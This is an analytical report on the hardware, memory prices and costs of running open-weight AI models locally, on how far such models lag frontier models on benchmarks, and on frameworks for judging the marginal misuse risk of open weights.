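A 32-billion-parameter model needs 64 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, more than any gaming card has, but only 16 GB at 4 bits. Real 4-bit files are slightly larger because they also store numbers for converting the compressed values back. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, allows 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5.

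Memory bandwidth sets an upper limit on speed:

ceiling, in tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

A dense model, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, uses every parameter for every token, so the chip reads the whole file each time.

The model also needs memory for its context, the text it is working on, because it stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recalculating them. Epoch assumes about 7 GB for a context of 8,000 tokens on a typical model for a gaming card, plus 2 GB for the software. Some reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, average 20,000 tokens per response. A context of that length would take about 16 GB, though it can be stored more compactly. The chip must also read the stored results for each new token, so a model slows down as a conversation grows.

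### Three worked cases

The bandwidth figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *The rise of local agentic computing faces a brutal reality* (2026).

| Model at 4 bits | Memory for weights | Machine | Weights read per token | Bandwidth | Ceiling (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, dense | 16 GB | Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card, 32 GB | 16 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 112 |
| 300 billion parameters, dense | 150 GB | AMD's 192 GB machine, 160 GB of it available for graphics | 150 GB | 256 GB/s | 1.7 |
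| 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion active | 525 GB | Apple Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip, 512 GB | 24.5 GB | 819 GB/s | 33, if the model fitted |

On the gaming card, the 32-billion-parameter model fits comfortably with a short context, taking about 25 GB in total. With a 20,000-token context it would need about 34 GB, so the owner would have to compress the context or move part of the model into the computer's ordinary memory. Even the 8,000-token context lowers the maximum speed to about 78 tokens a second, because the chip reads 23 GB for each token instead of 16 GB.

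AMD's claim that a shared-memory desktop can run a model with 300 billion parameters is correct. At 0.5 bytes per parameter, the weights take 150 GB of the 160 GB that the graphics processor can use. At Epoch's figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter, they would take 162 GB, and the owner would need slightly stronger quantisation to make them fit.

A dense model of this size would also be very slow. Most people read about five tokens a second, three times the ceiling in the table. These machines are better suited to mixture-of-experts models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits it takes up about 118 GB, and its ceiling on AMD's machine is 23 tokens a second.

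The trillion-parameter model would be quick enough for most purposes at 33 tokens a second, but it needs slightly more than the 512 GB of memory in the largest Mac Studio ever sold. Storing it at 3.5 bits per weight would reduce the weights to 459 GB. However, Tom's Hardware reports that Apple has stopped selling the 512 GB version, so a new buyer would have to link several smaller machines.

Four of AMD's machines could together hold the 4-bit version. If each held a quarter of the model's layers, every token would pass through all four in turn, and they would generate at most about 10 tokens a second. Linking machines this way adds memory but not speed. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter article about local AI, calls such groups of ordinary machines the real high end of the hobby, but one of the readers it describes is still waiting for software that can link three machines.

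### Measured speeds

Real machines run well below these ceilings. Published measurements are patchy, and some come from small websites. SpecPicks' *Qwen 3.6 27B vs Mistral 3.5 Medium* gives speeds for a dense model on several gaming cards. Intelligibberish (2026) repeats speeds reported by users. The ceilings in the table assume exactly 4 bits per parameter and a bandwidth of 1,008 GB/s for the RTX 4090, Nvidia's previous top gaming card.

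| Model and machine | Ceiling (tokens a second) | Reported speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, dense, on an RTX 5090 | 133 | 47 | SpecPicks |
| 27 billion parameters, dense, on an RTX 4090 | 75 | 32 | SpecPicks |
| 35 billion parameters, 3 billion active, on an RTX 4090 | 672 | 100–120 | Intelligibberish |
| 70 billion parameters, dense, on AMD's 128 GB machine | 7 | Low single digits | Tom's Hardware |

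Some of the gap exists because chips rarely reach their rated bandwidth. Independent testers measured about 212 GB/s on AMD's machine, compared with a theoretical 256 GB/s. Arithmetic and a series of small delays also add time to each token. These matter most for the mixture-of-experts model, whose active weights the chip could read in 1.5 milliseconds, about a sixth of the time each token takes at the reported speed.

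The ceiling is therefore most useful for ruling out models that would run too slowly, such as a dense 300-billion-parameter model on AMD's machine. It doesn't predict how fast a small mixture-of-experts model will run. For models that fit on a gaming card, speed is not a serious obstacle for a single user. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that commercial providers run that model, which is newer than the one SpecPicks tested but the same size, at about 64 tokens a second, only moderately faster than the RTX 5090.

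### The lag on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models a person could run on a single top gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch first calculated that the largest model that would fit entirely in the card's memory, at 4 bits per parameter, had 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then compared the trends for the best open-weight models below those limits and for frontier models.

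| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index at that time included the other two benchmarks. Epoch also warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. The longest lag came from the only measure based on users' preferences. This is consistent with Epoch's warning, but differences in style, among other things, could also explain it.

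Some of Epoch's other choices have the opposite effect and make the estimated lag longer. It excluded larger models that spill into ordinary memory and models quantised below 4 bits. Epoch says including them would reduce the lag modestly, though they would run more slowly or produce worse output.

### The home lag in 2026

These figures are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with newer models. Two comparisons from the first half of 2026 suggest the lag had changed little.

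In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on its index, equal to OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium setting. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released that month, scored 39, equal to GPT-5 at its low setting. GPT-5 had come out almost eight months before Gemma 4. But the settings control how long GPT-5 works on a problem, and neither small model was compared with its strongest setting, so the lag behind the frontier was probably longer.

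The other comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI gives a score of 144.9 to a hosted Qwen3.5 model, released in February 2026, that it identifies as having 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The weights of a model that size would fit on one gaming card. Its score is between those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released a year before it, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released ten months before it. Epoch's uncertainty range for the Qwen model is wide, from 141 to 151.

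Together, these comparisons suggest that models people could run at home in early 2026 were roughly eight months to a year behind the frontier. This is a rough inference from a few models, and it doesn't cover skills the benchmarks leave out.

More recent scores are harder to convert into months. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026. That was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and the latest DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion (Willison 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 57 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 60 in the same month.

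By November, Qwen3.8 27B's score had fallen to 20 points because Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder version of the index, on which the median for comparable models was 11. Comparing scores from different versions therefore cannot show whether home models are catching up.

Models with almost equal overall scores can also differ widely on individual tests. Both small models that matched GPT-5 in April did much worse on a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 −45, while GPT-5 scored −10 at both settings. A larger Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30. Artificial Analysis explains that more parameters help a model recall facts and that longer reasoning cannot close this gap. The small models did better on other work, and Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5's medium setting by 55 to 46 on tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

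A home user can fill some of the gaps in a model's knowledge by giving it documents, but the user has to know which documents matter. The gaps may therefore be most limiting for people who know little about a subject and depend on the model to guide them.

Practitioners disagree about how soon home machines will run models as capable as today's large ones. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Qwen3.8 27B almost matched GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index two months after the larger model's release, so either the forecast was too cautious or the index misses much of what makes the larger model better. In *Pocket Power*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) claims that leading capabilities reach laptops in three to four months and phones in 23 months. His laptop figure is far shorter than the comparisons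 above support.

### The lag of open-weight models of any size

Estimates for the best open-weight models are often shorter, but most of these models are too large for a home machine. GLM-5.2 needs about 377 GB of memory at 4 bits, more than twice what AMD's new machine can allocate to graphics. The shorter estimates describe what a company or well-funded group can run on rented or purchased servers.

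Epoch AI compared the best open-weight and closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that day's best open one. *How far behind are open models?* instead uses 17 benchmarks and measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model reaching it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers hacking skills, as does a later estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

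| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four months, counting an open model as caught up once its score is statistically hard to tell apart from the closed model's. The lag would be six months if the open model had to score higher. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a three-month lag, so the gap seems to have widened slightly.

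The difference between public and private benchmarks supports Epoch's warning about tuning. Developers can train on public questions, or adjust a model repeatedly until it answers them well, but they can't do this as easily with hidden ones. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the gap on real work may be larger still. It also gives two reasons why its estimate of the gap on private benchmarks might be too high. Outside companies may have hosted the open models badly during the tests, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one supposedly private benchmark.

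AISI's range comes from two tests of GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests.

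The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI also cautions that its result does not predict when open models will match the large jumps it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A seven-month lag is usually short, but models can improve a great deal in one release.

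These cyber figures don't apply to models that run on a gaming card. A 27-billion-parameter model would probably trail further in a long attack, where it has to follow a plan over many steps, but its strong scores as an agent make it hard to estimate how much further.

### What narrows or widens the home lag

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is one reason home models keep up. It can give a smaller model some of a large model's abilities. In January 2025, DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with about 33 billion parameters. On GPQA Diamond, the distilled model scored 62%, according to Epoch AI, while Alibaba's chat version of the same size had scored 47% four months earlier. By May, a distilled model with 8 billion parameters had reached 61%.

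Developers have also improved small models by other means. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B matched a 122-billion-parameter model in the same family, although the larger model uses only 10 billion parameters for each token. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that would fit on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same.

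The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, which assumes that a model with twice the index score is twice as intelligent. The final model also fits only in a heavily quantised version, with many of its parameters stored at roughly two bits, and this version may do worse than the original. Even allowing generously for that, the improvement is large, and owners got it without buying anything.

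Home users will find it harder to keep up if the leading companies improve their models mainly by adding parameters, because they will need more memory or have to wait for developers to compress the same ability into a smaller model. Nvidia's top gaming card went from 24 GB to 32 GB in one generation, which raised Epoch's size limit by less than half. AMD's new machine has 50% more memory than the old one but the same bandwidth, so it can hold larger models but not run them any faster. Memory prices may slow further increases in capacity.

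The leading companies also keep some of their best models private. Epoch counts only models with enough public test results, so its estimates probably understate how far ahead the companies are. Outsiders also can't distil a model that a company withholds, so developers of small models have less to copy.

### Running many copies at once

Hosted services also have an advantage when a task needs many copies of a model. A company might give each part of a programming project to a separate agent, or let 50 agents attempt the same problem and keep the best result. A data centre can spread these agents over many chips, while copies at home have to share one machine.

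They can at least share the weights. Each time the chip reads a dense model's parameters, it can use them to calculate the next token for every copy. But each copy has its own context, which takes up memory and which the chip must also read:

total tokens per second = copies × bandwidth ÷ (weights read + copies × context read)

On AMD's machine, a single copy of the 32-billion-parameter model with 7 GB of context could generate at most 11 tokens a second. Ten such copies would fit easily in memory, but together they could produce only about 30 tokens a second, or 3 each, which is less than three times the output of one copy. The RTX 5090 is much faster, but two such contexts would fill its memory. Models that store less for each token would do better, although mixture-of-experts models lose some of the benefit of sharing weights, because different copies tend to need different experts.

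Each run of AISI's simulated attack could use up to 100 million tokens, which gives an idea of how long agent work could take at home. Agents spend most of their tokens rereading instructions, files and earlier results, which a chip can process in large batches. In Artificial Analysis's tests of Qwen3.8 27B, new output made up about 1.3% of all tokens. SpecPicks ran an earlier 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, which read about 4,200 tokens a second and wrote 47.

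With that mix and those speeds, one run of 100 million tokens would take about 14 hours, or about 8 if the software never had to process the same text twice. AISI gave each model ten runs, which would occupy the card for three to six days if done one after another, and probably longer, because SpecPicks used short prompts. A company could do all ten runs at the same time.

A home user who has to make attempts in sequence rather than together mainly loses time. Ten attempts with a 5% chance of success each would give about a 40% chance of at least one success either way. The delay matters if defenders may repair a flaw in the meantime, or if the user wants to attack thousands of targets at once. It matters much less to someone who wants months of advice from a single copy.

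Data centres are also getting better at running agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand appears to be growing faster than supply, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so even people using hosted models cannot run unlimited copies. But someone at home who needs hundreds of copies will usually have to rent servers, and the cloud company then has at least some chance of noticing what they are doing.

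## How memory and accelerator prices decide who can run large models

Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop with 128 GB of shared memory, cost $3,999 when it went on sale in October 2025. A year later it cost $6,995, according to *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026). The main cause was a worldwide shortage of memory chips, which has raised the price of most machines that can hold a large model.

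The shortage stops some people from running capable models at home, although nobody intended it to restrict AI. It is therefore a rough guide to whom a deliberate hardware restriction would exclude.

### Why AI servers make ordinary memory scarce

DRAM is a computer's working memory, and it comes in several types. PCs and most servers use DDR5, phones and shared-memory desktops use LPDDR5X, and the newest gaming cards use GDDR7. Data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Factories make all of these types on silicon wafers. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together earned about 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from market researcher TrendForce in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

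The shortage began with accelerators, which need more HBM in each generation. DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) gives TrendForce's estimate that HBM will use 22% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but supply only 9% of the memory. A wafer of HBM therefore yields about a third as much memory as a wafer of other DRAM, so each extra gigabyte for an accelerator displaces nearly three that could have gone into PCs, phones or ordinary servers.

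In mid-2025, HBM3e, then the newest HBM, sold for more than four times the price of DDR5, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). Even with its lower yield, a wafer of HBM brought in roughly 1.6 times as much money as a wafer of DDR5, so memory makers moved capacity to HBM and ordinary memory became scarcer.

Ordinary memory became so expensive that a wafer of server DDR5 has earned more than a wafer of HBM since the first quarter of 2026, according to DRAMeXchange. This did not help PC buyers, because cloud companies wanted the DDR5 too. AI agents run many of their tools on ordinary processors, so these companies are adding general-purpose servers as well as accelerators. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter of 2026, although its sales nearly doubled.

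TrendForce puts HBM's share of wafers at 22%, up from 18% a year earlier. That contradicts Tom's Hardware, which attributes the shortage to makers shifting the "bulk" of their wafers to HBM. If the total number of wafers had stayed the same, the increase would have left about 5% fewer for everything else. Demand for server DDR5 now seems to matter at least as much as the shift to HBM.

A modest shortfall of memory can raise prices enormously because buyers can't easily do without it and makers can't quickly produce more. The research firm Counterpoint, cited by TechRadar, found that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4%.

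AI and cloud companies have signed three- to five-year agreements covering up to 70% of the big memory makers' capacity, according to Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*. Companies that make home computers are in a weak position to compete for the rest. DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) describes makers moving capacity from PC to server memory and limiting the supply of graphics memory, so the shortage affects gaming cards as well as shared-memory desktops.

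### How far prices have risen

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with memory makers. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025. DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) reports a further rise of 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026. For the rest of the year, the table uses TrendForce's forecasts, the latest from 1 December. The last column compounds the midpoints.

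| Quarter | Rise in contract price | Price level (third quarter of 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 45–50% | 148 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 93–98% | 288 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 58–63% (forecast) | 463 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13–18% (forecast) | 535 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) | 601 |

On these figures, ordinary memory costs large buyers about six times as much as it did in the summer of 2025. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* reports higher rises, about 80% for the second quarter and 40% for the third. The table's lower figures fit the industry's revenue better. Revenue and the table's price level both grew 3.6-fold between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, although the revenue also includes HBM.

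Some products rose in price faster than the average. TechRadar reports that the contract price of one common 2 GB DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or from about $4 to $24 a gigabyte.

Retail prices then rose too. Nvidia first raised the DGX Spark's price in February 2026 and blamed memory supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark gets $700 price hike as memory shortages bite*. Tom's Hardware Italia's *NVIDIA DGX Spark ancora più cara* lists prices that month for small desktops with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip. The later AMD prices in the table come from Funk and may be for a different model, so the comparison between the two sets of AMD prices is approximate.

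| Machine | Earlier price | Price in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | $3,999 (October 2025), $4,699 (February 2026) | $6,995 |
| DGX Spark, 64 GB | Not yet on sale | $4,999 |
| AMD mini PC, 128 GB | From $2,499 (February 2026) | $3,650 |
| AMD mini PC, 64 GB | No figure | $2,349 |

Memory probably explains most of the $3,000 increase in the Spark's price. If its memory had risen in price as much as the DDR5 chip, 128 GB would have cost about $2,500 more after a year. Between the two versions sold in October, the additional 64 GB costs about $2,000 in a Spark ($31 a gigabyte) and $1,300 in an AMD machine ($20 a gigabyte).

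Some buyers cannot get the memory at any price. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* reports that 128 GB systems sell for $7,000 to $9,000, if buyers can find one in stock. Apple withdrew the 512 GB Mac Studio, raised the price of its 256 GB upgrade and, in May, removed several other high-memory options. Gaming cards have also become more expensive. Nvidia's 32 GB RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 and has since sold for well above that.

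The 64 GB Spark makes sense for some people, because good models with 27 billion parameters fit in 32 GB. But the file for gpt-oss-120b is about 61 gibibytes, which would leave almost no room for the operating system or the text the model is processing.

### When memory might become cheaper

TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising through 2027, but more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecast increases of 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and at most 5% in each of the last two. Prices would then end 2027 8–31% higher than they ended 2026. According to Pritchard's *RAM Prices in 2027* (2026), contract prices would fall in 2028. Pritchard puts the average American price of a 32 GB DDR5 kit at about $675 and still rising.

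Memory price forecasts have a poor record. In October 2025, TrendForce raised its forecast for that quarter's price rise from 8–13% to 18–23%, and the actual rise was more than twice as large. *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised TrendForce's forecast for the following quarter from 55–60% to 90–95%, which was still slightly too low. The next forecast may not be too low as well.

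New factories are the most likely way to ease the memory shortage. Tom's Hardware reported in June that none of the three makers' new plants would reach volume production before late 2027. Until then, the companies mostly have to improve their manufacturing to get more memory from each wafer. Micron's first new factory in Idaho will not produce wafers until mid-2027, and the company says it cannot tell when supply will match demand. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030.

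These companies profit from high prices, and customers who expect scarcity are more likely to sign long contracts. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, a more independent source, notes in TechRadar that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived, which he expects in late 2027 or 2028.

Long-term memory contracts could delay cheaper hardware for home users. Micron has signed 26 agreements that require customers to pay for memory whether or not they take it, and it expects these to cover more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. Even if demand for AI fell, much of the new memory would still have a buyer. Home users will probably have to wait through 2027 for lower prices, and what happens after that is very uncertain.

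### Owning, renting or paying per token

High hardware prices matter less if people can use an equally good model some other way. For most people, paying a provider per token is far cheaper than buying a machine that can run a very large model.

If the trillion-parameter model from the earlier memory calculation, which needs 525 GB at four bits per parameter, writes 30 tokens a second and runs 10% of the time for three years (2,628 hours), it would write about 284 million tokens. Those tokens would cost about $1,200 at $4.18 per million, the list price of the French model Mistral Large 4.

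Five 128 GB DGX Sparks could together hold the model and would cost about $35,000. They would also be slower. If each held a fifth of the layers, memory bandwidth would limit them to about 11 tokens a second. They would have to run non-stop for 24 years to write $35,000 worth of tokens at that speed.

The third option is to rent accelerators and install the model on them. The table is based on eight H100s to hold the model and an assumed price of $3 an hour for each, since rental prices vary.

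| Option | Three years at 10% use | One week non-stop | Who could notice misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per token | $1,200 | $76 | The provider |
| Rent eight H100s | $63,000 | $4,000 | The cloud company, to a limited extent |
| Buy five DGX Sparks | $35,000 | $35,000, less resale value | Nobody |

Providers can charge so little because they use the same chips for many customers at once. A single user who rents eight H100s pays for all of them even when they are idle. Renting makes more sense for a short project or for running many copies of a model. It also compares better for smaller models. At the same assumed rate, renting one H100 to run gpt-oss-120b would cost about $7,900 over the three years, not much more than a Spark, which could run the same model more slowly.

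The calculation so far counts only the tokens a model writes, but providers also charge for the tokens it reads, which can make up most of the bill for an agent. In the Artificial Analysis tests described earlier, a model read about 76 tokens for each one it wrote. At that ratio, a model that wrote 284 million tokens would read about 21.6 billion, adding about $2,200 to the bill at ten cents per million tokens read, or $21,600 at one dollar. Providers often discount text that a model has already processed, so the actual cost would depend heavily on how much of the text was repeated.

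Agent work is therefore the strongest financial case for owning a machine, particularly with a small model. At the speeds SpecPicks measured on an RTX 5090, a 27-billion-parameter model could read and write about 18.5 billion tokens in 2,628 hours. Ignoring electricity, a buyer who got the card for $1,999 would recover that amount over those hours if the alternative was a provider charging more than 11 cents per million tokens for input and output alike. The r/LocalLLaMA member who compared costs found a provider that charged about five cents. Someone who already owns the card for games pays only for electricity.

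Electricity alone can cost almost as much as buying the same tokens from a provider. If the five Sparks drew one kilowatt between them, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, their electricity would cost about $390 over the three years. They would generate about 105 million tokens in that time, which a provider would sell for about $440.

Somebody who bought a Spark for $3,999 could perhaps resell it for more now, but somebody who pays $6,995 risks a large loss if prices fall in 2028. The value of privacy is harder to estimate. For a therapist who won't send patients' words to a company, the alternative to a local machine is not a cheap hosted model but no AI at all.

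The shortage also raises providers' costs. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and that their total spending will grow by half in 2027. For every $100 they spend in 2026, these forecasts imply that spending on memory will rise from $47 to $102 in 2027, while spending on everything else will fall from $53 to $48. IT之家 reports that Nvidia may cut the HBM in each Rubin Ultra accelerator by a third so that it can make more of them with the available memory. Hosted models could therefore become more expensive too, though providers can spread the cost across many users.

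### Whom high prices exclude

People with little money or only a casual interest give up first, including some hobbyists who would otherwise have bought a Spark out of curiosity. PC shipments fell from 78.5 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 62.7 million a year later, according to a count by the research firm IDC cited in TechRadar. Few of those buyers wanted to run large models, but the fall is consistent with people putting off purchases as computers become more expensive.

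Small companies are at a disadvantage even when they can afford the hardware. Large buyers have contracts, some of which limit price increases. Tom's Hardware reports that some smaller buyers receive quotes that change by the hour. Gerry Chen, head of the memory company Team Group, warned in November that the shortage would reach a point where "even money can't buy goods". He sells memory, so he may be exaggerating, but he also has to buy chips from the three makers.

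In poorer countries, the same machine costs a much larger share of a typical income. Gomes describes small organisations that adapt open models on ordinary servers because they have little access to cloud GPUs. These organisations could lose their most practical way to use AI independently.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained on a podcast that PCs hold too much of a scarce supply of memory, which he called "quite terrible", according to TechRadar. After a backlash, he said people had taken his remarks out of context and that he wanted them to have plenty of memory. Efficiency is one argument for his original remark, since memory in a data centre can serve many people, while home computers are often idle. But moving memory from PCs to data centres would also make more people dependent on companies such as OpenAI.

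High hardware prices restrict well-funded attackers the least. A criminal group that expects to make hundreds of thousands of dollars from ransomware could treat a $35,000 machine as an ordinary business expense. The cost is trivial for a government. Either could also rent eight H100s for a week for about $4,000, through a front company if the cloud provider checked identities.

High hardware prices are more likely to stop a lone attacker with little money than a well-funded one, and this is the best argument for their value as a safety measure. The lone attacker may also have the least skill and so gain the most from a model's help. But high prices only discourage new purchases, and such a person could run a smaller model on a gaming card they already own.

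In the earlier example of ten attackers among 10 million users, suppose high prices keep half of all users from running the model, but only two of the attackers. Five million people lose access, and the expected number of successful attacks falls only from 1 to 0.82. These figures are invented, and the drop would be larger if attackers were as poor as everyone else. Even then, a government could not raise the price to stop more attackers without also excluding more ordinary users.

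### Higher prices against smaller models

Memory and accelerator prices can keep a dangerous capability out of people's homes only if they rise faster than developers reduce the memory it needs. So far, developers appear to have reduced memory needs faster than prices have risen, at least for the abilities that benchmarks measure.

GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 27B, released two months apart, had almost equal scores on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026. At four bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 needs about 377 GB of memory and the Qwen model needs 13.5 GB. Memory for GLM-5.2 would have cost $1,640 at the October 2025 price of DDR5 chips, about $4.35 a gigabyte. Memory for the Qwen model cost about $320 at the September 2026 price of $24 a gigabyte. The total was lower because the Qwen model needs 96% less memory, even though the price per gigabyte had risen more than fivefold.

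This comparison exaggerates how quickly memory needs fall, because a smaller model might have been able to earn the same score when GLM-5.2 came out. The distilled models from 2025 also suggest that memory needs are falling, since one with 8 billion parameters almost matched the science score that one with about 33 billion had earned four months earlier. But four months of results on one benchmark are not enough to establish a long-term rate.

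A more cautious assumption is that the memory needed for a fixed level of capability halves every six months. At that rate, after the DGX Spark's 75% price rise in a year, a buyer with a fixed budget would need to wait about five months to afford the same capability as before. If the whole machine had become 5.5 times as expensive, as the DDR5 chip did, the wait would be about 15 months.

A delay of that length could give defenders useful time, but nobody planned it, and it ends sooner for attackers with more money.

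Small models recall facts less well than larger models with similar overall benchmark scores. If help with a biological weapon depends on remembering many obscure details, memory prices might restrict access to that help for longer than the scores suggest, though an attacker could partly compensate by giving a small model the right papers.

A government could try to maintain the barrier by taxing machines with a lot of memory. As models shrank, it would have to raise the tax and eventually extend it to ordinary gaming PCs to keep the same capability equally expensive. Even then, a determined attacker could avoid the tax by buying a used graphics card from a neighbour.

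## How much harm locally run models add

A tax on memory, a ban on publishing weights and a lock on home computers would all burden ordinary users. Whether any of them is worth the burden depends on marginal risk, the harm that local models add beyond what people could already do with a search engine, a hosted chatbot or older software. Researchers have good evidence of marginal risk for only a few kinds of misuse, and many claims about the worst kinds are still forecasts.

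### Six questions about added harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into six questions to answer separately for each kind of misuse. The table shows their answers for two kinds.

| Question | Finding software flaws automatically | Sexual images altered without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states | Individuals or online groups, targeting people they know or public figures |
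| How large is the risk without open models? | Attackers already use free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs exist, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| What defences already exist? | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Websites can remove the images, but the software is already widespread |
| What evidence is there that open models add to the risk? | No known case of successful malicious use | Vast numbers of images, and several real incidents |
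| How easily can people defend against the addition? | Defenders can use the same models | With difficulty, because the models run on phones and laptops |
| What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Verdict in 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

Many arguments fail on the fourth question. An open-weight model's accurate description of a dangerous virus proves little if Wikipedia has the same description. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their questions and found six of them incomplete. Those six could still be correct, but on their own they could not establish that open models had added to the danger.

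The test's designers acknowledge that it doesn't compare the added harm with the benefits of a release, so it cannot show whether a developer should publish. They also acknowledge that it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Why the US government chose to monitor

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used a similar test in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that President Biden had ordered. The report counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models. And it must come from future models and go beyond the risk from models that people can already download.

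NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and act when a risk crossed one. It called the time between a capability appearing in closed models and in open ones the "policymaking runway", because a restriction works best before the first open release.

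A drawback of the third comparison is that each release raises the baseline for the next. NTIA partly anticipated this problem when it warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

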